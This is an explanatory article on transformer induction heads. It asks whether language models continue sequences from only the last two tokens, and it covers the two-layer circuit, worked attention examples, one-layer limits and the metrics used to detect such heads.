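# Do transformers continue sequences from only the last two tokens? Induction heads and how many tokens they match

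## What "only the last two tokens" could mean

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It helps the model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same input. If an unusual surname appears in the first line of a story and its first half appears again in the tenth line, an induction head raises the probability of the second half. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named and described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied small models built at the AI company Anthropic. They found that the heads also continue repeated sequences of random words and symbols, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help.

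In the simplest account, an induction head looks up earlier occurrences of the last token in the input and copies whatever came next. The claim that transformers continue sequences from only the last one or two tokens may be roughly right for some models if it describes what they search for earlier in the input, though researchers are still working out how far. The claim is false if it means that nothing else affects the prediction.

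### How a transformer predicts the next token

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word. In practice, models predict tokens, which can be words, parts of words or symbols. The last token of the input is the current token, and the model predicts the next token from that position.

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one running vector for each position in the input. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, because every layer of the network adds its output to it and leaves the rest in place. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer normally has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, and a feedforward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector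 at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output is in it.

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query (what this position looks for), a key (what it offers for matching) and a value (what other positions receive from it if they match). At position $i$ the head compares its query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into weights:

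$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head adds up the values in these proportions, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and writes a transformed version of the sum into the residual stream at position $i$. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Queries and keys settle where information comes from, and values settle what moves.

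After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The same exponentiate-and-normalise step (the softmax) turns these logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

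### Models that really do use two tokens

The phrase "only the last two tokens" exactly fits the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each token from the two before it. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 before it, so a bigram model uses only the previous token.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so a bigram model trained on this corpus gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". A trigram model also uses the word before "I". Only "am" follows "Sam I" in the corpus, so its probability there is 1. After an "I" that opens a sentence, "am" and "do" each occur once, so each gets 1/2.

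All such models rely on the Markov assumption that the recent past is enough to predict the next token. An order-k Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the previous k tokens. A trigram model therefore treats text as a chain of order two, in which tokens before the last two have no effect on the prediction.

### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase could mean that a transformer's whole prediction depends only on the last two tokens, as in a trigram model. If this *window claim* were true, replacing all earlier tokens would leave every predicted probability unchanged.

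The phrase could also mean that the model uses the last one or two tokens as a search key. Under this *search-key claim*, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the same tokens, possibly hundreds of positions back, and copies the token that followed.

It could also mean that the final position puts most of its attention weight on the last two tokens. This *attention claim* is both the easiest to check by looking at a picture and the easiest to misread.

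### Why the window claim fails

The inputs "A X B … A X" and "A X D … A X" both end in A X. The letters stand for arbitrary tokens and the dots for the same unrelated filler. If the window claim were true, and the prediction depended only on the last two tokens, the model would give B the same probability after both inputs. A model that copies from its context violates this claim, because it favours B after the first input and D after the second.

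The argument relies on the observation that trained transformers copy in this way. Elhage and colleagues showed a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads attended to the tokens due to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the copying rule applies whatever the tokens are, so the heads cannot be reading from a memorised table of n-grams. Even a complete table would not support the window claim, because the right continuation of A X changes from one input to the next and a table indexed by A X has only one entry.

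The same argument applies to longer windows. Two inputs that agree on their last 50 tokens and differ before that would rule out a 50-token window, provided the model can copy over the longer distance.

Results on ordinary text also suggest that models use more than the last two tokens. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and found that loss falls as the context grows. A model that used only the last two tokens would predict the 500th no better than the 50th, unless later parts of texts happened to be easier to predict from the two preceding tokens.

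The window claim holds for the degenerate case of a transformer with no layers. Such a model maps the current token directly to logits, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer is enough to make the claim false, even without an induction head. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models without MLPs as a bigram model plus a collection of "skip-trigrams", in which a token further back changes what the current token predicts. For instance, if "keep" occurs earlier, "mind" becomes more likely after "in".

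On some inputs, large models can still behave as if they had a short window. "Obama" is a good guess after "Barack" in almost any context, so a model that predicts it will agree with a bigram table even if it isn't one. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models of up to about a billion parameters for a small subset of parameters that would reproduce bigram predictions with all the others (apart from the embeddings and normalisation) set to zero. Roughly 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. The token-by-token losses of the best subnetworks correlated with those of a true bigram model at 0.96 or higher, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the complete models. The models therefore contain a bigram predictor, and removing it badly damages them, but their full predictions regularly differ from the ones it makes.

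In natural text, a somewhat longer stretch of recent tokens is often enough to predict the next one. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took places where a model of seven or eight billion parameters confidently predicted the right next token from the full text. They then showed the model only the most recent tokens, adding earlier ones until it made the correct prediction again. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, it needed no more than the last 96 tokens. The shortest stretch they tried was 32 tokens, sixteen times the two-token window, so the experiment is no evidence for a two-token limit. It also tested only whether the right token clearly ranked first. When the researchers required the whole probability distribution to stay close to the original, the models needed more context, and under a strict threshold some shorter texts needed nearly all of it. This stricter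 test is the relevant one because the two-token claim concerns the whole distribution.

### Why attention on the last two tokens settles little

Suppose that in a later layer the final position puts 90 percent of its attention on the last two positions. This would not show that the model uses only the last two tokens, because earlier layers have already mixed information from further back into the vectors at those positions. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" takes up information from "chicken" and "road" as it passes through the layers.

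Suppose an induction head in layer 5 of a 12-layer model copies B from 400 tokens back into the residual stream at the final position. Every head in layers 6 to 12 could then attend to the final position alone. Averaged over the model, the attention patterns would look very local, but the output would still depend on a token 400 positions away.

Attention weights can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a head moves each token's value vector multiplied by its attention weight. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to certain tokens by default when nothing matches. For induction heads, the default is the first token of the input, usually a fixed beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker. Its value vector is small, so even a very large weight may move almost no information. A model limited to a two-token window could still put most of its attention on the first position,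 so the window claim does not imply the attention claim either.

We can learn just as little about the search key from the attention claim. A head that blends the last two tokens might only be supplying context for a guess based on training statistics, without any search taking place. When an induction head does find a match, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, far back in the input. The tokens in the search key affect which distant position receives the attention weight, but they need not receive much of it themselves. The two-layer circuit also has a head in an earlier layer that attends one position back to prepare the keys, but you couldn't tell from its attention pattern alone that it takes part in a long-distance search.

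### How long is the search key?

These objections don't rule out the search-key claim, under which the answer can come from anywhere in the input but the model uses only the last two tokens to find it. An induction head with a two-token key would resemble a trigram model that takes its counts from the current input instead of a training corpus. Treating induction heads as counters is the standard idealisation. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), earlier analyses of the circuit on Markov chains and n-grams assumed that attention selects only exact matches, which reduces the prediction to counting what followed those matches.

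The open question is the match length, meaning how many tokens of the prefix (the run just before the token to be predicted) must match an earlier stretch before the model copies what followed. The textbook answer is one. Elhage and colleagues already had reason to doubt that this answer was complete, because some of their two-layer models developed a head that attended a bit further back than the previous token, presumably so that some induction heads could match more than one token.

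Simple repetition cannot decide the matter. In a random sequence without chance repeats, played twice, each token in the second pass has exactly one earlier occurrence. A one-token key and a two-token key lead to the same place, and the model continues the sequence correctly with either. The test has to make the current token ambiguous. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, a blog post about a two-layer model, uses this input:

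A X B … C X D … A X

The current token, X, occurred twice before, once followed by B and once by D. A head that matches only X favours B and D equally, while a head that also matches the token before it, A, finds only one earlier A X and should favour B. Under the window claim, swapping B and D in the input would not change the prediction.

A head can use the token before X a little or a lot. Suppose a match on X adds $a$ to a position's attention score and a match on the token before X adds $b$. The position of B then scores $a + b$ and the position of D scores $a$. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so B receives $e^b$ times as much attention as D. This ratio is 1 when $b = 0$, about 2.7 when $b = 1$, and about 20 when $b = 3$. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that trained models use soft matching of this sort to blend predictions from several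 context lengths.

The tie may not be perfectly even to begin with. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a companion post, reports that when one token has had two different successors, the induction head slightly favours the later one. In the sequence above, the later one is D, so this bias cannot explain a preference for B. Reversing the order of the two stretches gives a further check.

The other complication is harder to remove. If the model favours B, it must have used the A before the final X, because nothing else separates the two candidates. But it may not have matched A and X as an ordered pair, since a head that kept a rough, unordered blend of recent tokens would also favour B. The same design extends to longer keys. In "A X Y B … C X Y D … A X Y", the last two tokens fit B and D equally well, so only a model that uses the third-to-last token can break the tie.

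## How the two-layer induction circuit works

The textbook induction circuit matches exactly one token, the current one. It needs two attention heads in different layers. On the input "A B … A", it works like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B's position to the position before it and adds a copy of A to B's residual stream. That position now carries two facts: the token here is B, and A came just before it.
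2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A. The query matches the "preceded by A" part of the key at B's position, so most of the attention goes there.
3. The head's value path reads the token at that position, B, and writes it into the residual stream at the second A.
4. The output layer turns this into a higher logit for B.

The previous-token head labels every position with the token before it, even before anything has repeated, so the earlier positions already have their labels when the model reaches the second A.

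### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues describe the induction head by splitting its weights into two parts. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the head computes its query, key and value as $W_Q x_i$, $W_K x_i$ and $W_V x_i$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j .$$

With the resulting attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, the head writes

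$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which settles where the head looks, is the query-key or QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$, which settles what it copies from there, is the output-value or OV circuit.

Both circuits can be expanded into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In an ideal induction head, both tables have large entries on the diagonal, so A in the query matches A in the key, and attending to B raises the logit of B.

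### Key-composition

The QK circuit can only compare what the two residual streams contain. Before the first attention layer, the stream at position $j$ holds the embedding $e(t_j)$ of its own token, plus information about its position. An ideal previous-token head adds the token before it:

$$x_j = e(t_j) + W_O^{1} W_V^{1}\, e(t_{j-1}).$$

The induction head's score now includes the term

$$e(t_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{1} W_V^{1}\, e(t_{j-1}),$$

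which compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this key-composition, or K-composition: the output of an earlier head supplies part of a later head's keys. Earlier heads can also feed into queries or values. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, composition through values made little difference to the loss when they removed it.

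They also checked whether the trained weights match and copy tokens as the theory requires. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and copying circuits. This is good evidence but not proof, because even a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can lower the logits of some tokens it should copy.

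A software bug in the original analysis of the two-layer model hid some of the connections between heads. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model behind the textbook account may therefore have used keys with information about more than one token.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs to read a list of item-label pairs and give the label of a queried item. In the trained model, the first layer attends one position back, the second layer matches on the token that the first retrieved, and the output layer emits the token that the second retrieved. A simplified version of the model learned the task with only three trainable parameters, one for each of these operations. The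 task never requires matching more than one token, so the result shows that training can produce the textbook circuit, but not that language models match only one token.

A head called an "induction head" doesn't necessarily use this mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that Anthropic's researchers defined the term twice, once as a mechanism in two-layer models and once by behaviour on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues gave the behavioural definition, which requires a head to attend to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated, and to raise that token's logit. Their definition mentions matching "the current and/or recent tokens" but doesn't specify how many tokens must match.

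### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the input "A B C A" after a BOS marker. Each token gets a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. BOS gets only zeros. At each position, the residual stream has one slot for the current token and another for the previous token. The previous-token head fills in the second slot.

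The induction head takes its query from the own-token slot of the final A and its keys from the previous-token slots. In this example, a match scores 4 (after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$) and everything else scores 0.

| Position | Token | Own-token slot | Previous-token slot | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 1 | A | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
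| 2 | B | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | C | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0.017 |

The weights come from the softmax. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$, position 2 receives $54.6/(54.6+4) \approx 0.932$.

The values come from the own-token slots. Adding them up in these proportions gives about 0.034 for A (which occurs twice), 0.932 for B, 0.017 for C and 0 for D. Suppose the output layer multiplies this vector by 5 and reads nothing else. The logits are then about 0.17, 4.66, 0.09 and 0, and a second softmax gives these probabilities:

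| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Without the induction head, all four logits would be zero and each token would have a probability of 0.25. The calculation does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so if D replaced B in the input, D would have a probability of 0.970.

The same circuit cannot resolve the ambiguous sequence "A X B … C X D … A X". This example omits the filler, adds X to the vocabulary and keeps all other settings. The query is X, and X stands before both B and D, so the positions of B and D both score 4. Each position receives 47 percent of the attention, and B and D each get a probability of about 0.43.

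The two stretches tie because B's position carries only the label "preceded by X". The final position carries "preceded by A", but the matching label that would distinguish the stretches is at the first X, one position before B, where the head doesn't attend. To break the tie, the model has to copy A two positions forward, to B, for instance with a second head in the first layer that copies from two positions back, as in the construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*.

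### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at B's position depends only on B and the position number, and the query depends on the second A. The score between them is therefore the same whether or not A came just before B. The earlier A does match the query, but attending to it retrieves A, not B. Muşat and colleagues explain that B and the second A initially share no information.

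One-layer models have to rely on skip-trigrams such as "keep … in mind" instead. Elhage and colleagues note that a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the unwanted "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because separate circuits determine where the head looks and what it predicts.

A large enough one-layer model could still store enough information to handle short inputs. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves how large it would have to be. The proof uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds an index into that string. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his index. Alice doesn't know the index, so her message needs at least k bits.

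They then turn the game into an induction problem. The input lists Alice's bits, and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he needs and a zero before each of the others. The input ends with a second question mark. A model that performs induction must output the bit after the first question mark, which is the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the final position is a ratio of two sums over positions. Each term depends only on the token at its position, the position's number and the final query. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her bits without knowing Bob's index, and send him only the totals. The totals take up roughly h × m × p bits, where h is the number of heads, m is the embedding dimension and p is the number of bits of precision. If the model solves the task, this product must grow at least in proportion to the input length n. A two-layer model can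 solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n, provided the vocabulary is no larger than n.

Sanford and colleagues define the task as copying the token that followed the *most recent* earlier occurrence of the current token. Under this definition, the correct answer for the ambiguous sequence is D, whereas the circuit in the worked example gives a tie. Neither the definition nor the circuit uses the token before X.

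Training experiments show the same gap between one and two layers. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated character sequences with statistics taken from Shakespeare, but gave a few trigger characters a fixed successor within each sequence. The successors were drawn again for every new sequence. From a trigger's second occurrence on, a two-layer model predicted its successor with over 99 percent accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 percent if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent. The induction head responded only to the trigger characters when these were the same in every sequence, but to every repeated character when they varied.

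### Smeared keys

The proof assumes that each key depends on a single token. Olsson and colleagues changed this with what they called smeared keys, which mix each key with the one before it:

$$\hat{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The key at B's position now contains part of A's key, while the value is still B's. One layer can therefore match A and copy B without a previous-token head.

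In the worked example, an even mix of each position's own key and the previous key would give B's position the same score as both positions of A, because the own keys at the A positions also contain A. A head that learns to put nearly all the weight on the previous key recovers the original result.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning (the fall in loss as the context grows), which they otherwise lacked, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than usual. One-layer models had therefore lacked it largely because their keys could not include information from the previous token. Olsson and colleagues caution that this result identifies a minimal mechanism and that larger models may also use others.

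In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let each head mix its keys and values with those of the previous position. They proved that a single such layer can perform induction exactly. On random sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, one such layer learned the task perfectly and much faster than two ordinary layers, while one ordinary layer did poorly.

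Accuracy also depends on whether previous-token information is added to the queries or the keys. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) tested several variants in very small one-layer models. Accuracy was 0.949 when they added this information to the keys alone, 0.811 when they added it to both queries and keys, and below chance when they added it to the queries alone. This fits the textbook account, in which the candidate positions need to carry the previous-token label. On another version of the induction task, however, the same researchers got their best results without adding this information to either.

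### Can a model of finite width copy every token?

The worked example gives every token its own coordinate and reserves separate space for the previous token. Real models don't have that much room. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 in each head. The circuit has to store A alongside B at B's position, then pass B through one or a few of these narrow heads. This seems impossible to do for every A and B without heavy compression.

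There are two proposals for how a model might fit both A and B into the residual stream. Under the *separate-subspace hypothesis*, B occupies only part of the stream, and the previous-token head writes a compressed version of A into the rest. The induction head then copies a compressed version of B to the final position. A can be compressed roughly because the model only has to recognise it, but B must be preserved well enough for the model to pick it out from the whole vocabulary.

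Under the *subtraction hypothesis*, the previous-token head writes −A to B's position, which then holds B − A. This vector serves as both key and value. The final position already holds A, so adding the copied vector gives (B − A) + A = B. A cancels only if both copying steps preserve it almost exactly, and the second step must also preserve B.

Neither proposal needs perfect copies. Bietti and colleagues treat weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors as a sum of products:

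$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

Multiplying the matrix by $u_i$ returns the vectors paired with it, plus noise from the overlap between $u_i$ and the other stored inputs. The noise is small because random vectors in $d$ dimensions overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In this picture, the previous-token head "remaps" A to a new vector nearly at right angles to the ordinary token vectors, and the induction head stores the pairing between each token and its remapped version. A and B can then share a position without either needing reserved dimensions.

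Limited width makes copying noisy but still possible. For a rough estimate, suppose a 64-dimensional head copies B as a random unit vector, and the output layer scores each of 50,000 random token vectors by 20 times its overlap with the copy. B scores 20, while most wrong tokens score within a few points of zero and the highest-scoring one gets about 10, so B still receives over 99 percent of the probability.

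Real token vectors aren't random, though, and heads also serve other functions. Bietti and colleagues' model had 128 dimensions for 65 characters, which is far more dimensions per token than a language model has. Xu and colleagues found that two ordinary layers learned induction very poorly when the residual stream had only eight dimensions.

An experiment on a two-layer attention-only model, with 256 dimensions and eight heads of 32 dimensions per layer, tested how evenly induction works across tokens. It used inputs of the form "… A B … A", with ten random tokens in each gap, and compared them with versions in which all tokens except the last were shuffled. The *induction strength* is the difference in the log-odds of B:

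$$S = \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{original})}{1-P(B \mid \text{original})} - \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}{1-P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}.$$

B is in both versions, so its mere presence can't produce a high score. What changes is that B rarely follows A after shuffling.

Induction strength was high for almost all of the 10,000 tokens tested, so the model doesn't save space by handling only a small set of them. But the strength, averaged for each token over 256 sequences in either role, varied widely between tokens. The variation was about as large for tokens in the role of A as in the role of B. This counts against the separate-subspace hypothesis, which predicts more variation for B because a poor copy does more damage there.

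The model also systematically promoted some wrong tokens. Tokens whose output vectors resembled B's had an induction strength roughly halfway between that of B and that of random tokens. Induction strength dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, but much less from the first neighbour to the fifteenth. The experimenter took this as a sign of some further process that neither hypothesis predicts, but there may be a simpler explanation. A vector overlaps completely with itself, and if its nearest neighbours all overlap with it by similar, smaller amounts, even a faithful copy of B would produce this pattern.

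The experimenter concluded that neither hypothesis explains the results well. The separate-subspace hypothesis, at least in its simple form, fits the comparison of A and B poorly. The subtraction hypothesis fits it better because it requires good copies of both tokens, but no result specifically supports it. The experiment covered only the model's inputs and outputs, so finding out whether B's position holds something like B − A would require measurements inside the model.

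Models can also use several heads together, which can carry more information about B than any single head could. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to label images from examples and found several induction heads whose effects added up. The model reached about 98 percent accuracy with only the strongest of these heads active, and about the same with only the others. Three previous-token heads fed into the induction heads in overlapping combinations. The task had only five labels, so limited capacity in each head is very unlikely to explain this redundancy. A model trained with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly.

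There is also some evidence of sharing in a larger language model. In preliminary work on an 18-layer transformer, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (*Progress on Attention*) broke the model down into simple "features" that move information between positions. Tying each feature to a single head typically required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found no sharp divide between features that copy a little information and those that copy a lot.

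Limited space constrains match length because each additional token in the search key requires another label at B's position. The exact construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gives every label its own set of coordinates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token match would need 150,000 dimensions, about 200 times the width of GPT-2 small. A trained model that matches two or more tokens must therefore compress the labels, and its matches will probably be approximate.

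## How attention patterns are measured and what they show

Nobody can tell from a model's architecture which of its heads will become induction heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a 12-layer model three times from the same random starting weights (except for the embeddings), and the induction heads formed in different places each time. So researchers have to look for them in each model, usually by recording where each head attends while the model processes a repeating sequence.

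### The repeated-random-token test

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a block of N tokens at random from the vocabulary, and put a BOS marker in front if the model saw one in training.
2. Append an exact copy of the block.
3. Run the model on the whole sequence and record every head's attention pattern.
4. For each token in the second copy, read off the weight on the token that followed it in the first copy.
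5. Average these weights over all positions and over many random sequences.

The correct successors lie on a diagonal of the attention pattern. In "P Q R S P Q R S", the second P is at position 5 and its successor, Q, is at position 2, three positions back. The second Q has to look from position 6 to position 3, which is again three back. With a block of N tokens, the distance is always N − 1. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses blocks of 1,000 common tokens, computes an average equivalent to

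$$S_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, not counting BOS. The sum leaves out the final token, because in the first copy nothing followed it except the start of the second. This average is the prefix-matching score, which some papers call the induction score.

A head scores 1 if it always puts all its attention on the correct successor, and about 0.69/N if it spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to in a block of N tokens. For a block of 128 tokens, the even spread scores about 0.005. Fittschen and colleagues measured about 0.006 in an untrained model.

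The exact diagonal in an attention pattern shows which token a head attends to. In a small two-layer model, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows the first layer's attention concentrated one position back and the second layer's N − 1 positions back, in the second half of the sequence only. A head that attends N positions back, to the earlier copy of the current token, is called a duplicate-token head. *HeadMem* (2026) reports both kinds of attention, to the matching token and to the token after it, among heads that retrieve information for answering questions. As a group, these heads attend to the token after the match in the Llama and Mistral models tested, but to the matching token in Qwen2.5.

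Random tokens rule out memorised phrases such as "once upon a time". Olsson and colleagues also wanted to exclude heads that attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next. In a random sequence, no token is more plausible than another, so a head can find the right one only by using the repetition.

The score gives very little information about match length, however, because simple repetition produces the same diagonal for short and long matches. A head that needed three matching tokens would miss only the first two positions of the second copy, which would lower its score by less than 2 percent with 128 tokens per block. Olsson and colleagues report that the simplest induction heads match just one preceding token, but that they often saw heads make a fuzzy match over several. Both kinds of head can score close to 1.

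### Settings and cut-offs

Fittschen and colleagues use 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. They call a head an induction head if its prefix-matching score exceeds 0.3, and a previous-token head if it puts, on average, more than half of its attention on the preceding token.

These cut-offs are conventions. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the ranked scores for both types of head fell gradually from the top, without an obvious gap for a cut-off. The right cut-off also depends on the length of the block. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used blocks of only 8 to 20 tokens, for which evenly spread attention scores about 0.05 on average, and treated scores up to about 0.1 as noise.

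| Source | Tokens per block | Copies | Sequences averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 | 2 | 100 |
| *Measuring Affinity* | 100 | 2 | 128 |
| Fittschen and colleagues | 128 | 2 | 16 |
| *HeadMem* | 200 | 2 | 8 |

Some papers use a different formula under the same name. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, divide the attention on correct successors by the total attention over all the pairs of positions they consider. In their small GPT-2 models, the heads they counted as induction heads averaged 0.0024 after training on one dataset and 0.05 after training on their largest dataset, so a cut-off of 0.3 makes no sense on that scale.

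They also selected heads by a different rule. They looked at each head's attention from ten positions before the earlier copy of the current token to ten after, and counted the head as an induction head if its attention peaked exactly one position after that copy. By this rule, a model with 144 heads had four induction heads before training and 20 after. Chance alone would produce about seven, since a randomly placed peak has a 1 in 21 chance of landing on the right position.

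In the trained heads, attention faded gradually over the few tokens after the successor, with a time constant of about three tokens. A score computed from a single diagonal misses this spread.

### Does the head also copy?

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they test separately with a copying score. To compute it, they run the model on 25 random tokens, convert the head's output directly into logits, subtract the average logit and set negative values to zero. The score is the attended token's share of the increase among all tokens in the sample, rescaled to range from −1 to 1.

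A head can score high on matching but low on copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies text word for word, with a matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which helps translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on matching but only 0.20 on copying. On repeated random tokens, the translation head attends to the right place at least as reliably as the copying head, but its direct effect on the right token's logit is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

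*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head, without a copying score. It cites an earlier pruning experiment in which a model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly as heads were removed, starting with the first ones, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little. This is a good reason not to select heads by copying score alone, but it doesn't show that every head with the right attention pattern copies well. The translation head, for example, has the pattern but doesn't copy well. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, averages a matching part and a copying part into one score, so the score doesn't show which part is weak.

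Chen and colleagues have indirect evidence that matching alone is too narrow a measure. They studied which training texts help an induction head form in Pythia, a family of open research models. To identify the most influential texts, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They then retrained the models with those texts duplicated or left out.

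The method selects texts using a measure of how well the head works. The usual measure was how much the head's output raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated sequences, which depends on all of the head's weights. Texts selected using the prefix-matching score, which depends on where the head attends but not on what it outputs, had less effect on the head. The value and output weights therefore seem to carry information about the head's development that is absent from the attention pattern.

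For at least one head, though, the attention pattern was a good indicator of the head's effect. In the smallest Pythia model, Chen and colleagues set the output of the strongest induction head to zero and measured how far the logit of C fell on sequences of the form "A B C … A B". This drop tracked the prefix-matching score throughout training. The tokens in the pattern were random and unique, so matching B alone would have been enough to find C.

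### Finding previous-token heads

A head's previous-token score is its average attention from each token to the one before it. Olsson and colleagues measured it on ordinary text, but several later studies use random tokens. Averaging over many random sequences evens out the effects of particular tokens and leaves the effect of position.

Models with positional embeddings allow a more direct test. These models start each position with the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a positional embedding $p_i$. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, and leaving out normalisation, the attention score in the first layer has four terms:

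$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j .$$

Running the model on positional embeddings alone keeps only the last term, and running it on token embeddings alone keeps only the first.

In the blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell did both for a first-layer head in a two-layer attention-only model, and plotted the attention from position 8. With positions only, all of it went to position 7, the previous token. With tokens only, all of it went to BOS, because the average score was nearly the same for every other token. The complete model split its attention mainly between BOS and position 7, with about 0.07 on each of positions 6 and 8. The head therefore finds the previous token by position, and the token embeddings mostly blur the peak and pull some attention towards BOS. (Another head in the same layer attends mainly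 two positions back, with a broader peak.)

The first position was an exception. On positional embeddings alone, the head could not look back from position 1 to position 0, where BOS normally stands. Farrell tried inputs of the form "A B … A" without BOS, so that the first A was at position 0. The model gave B a probability of about 0.000007, compared with an average of 0.055 when A and B followed a BOS marker. Farrell suspects this is because the model always saw BOS during training, but did not trace the failure to the attention pattern specifically. In a long repeated block, the failure would affect only one pair of tokens. But Olsson and colleagues warn that without a start marker, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores on the test sequences.

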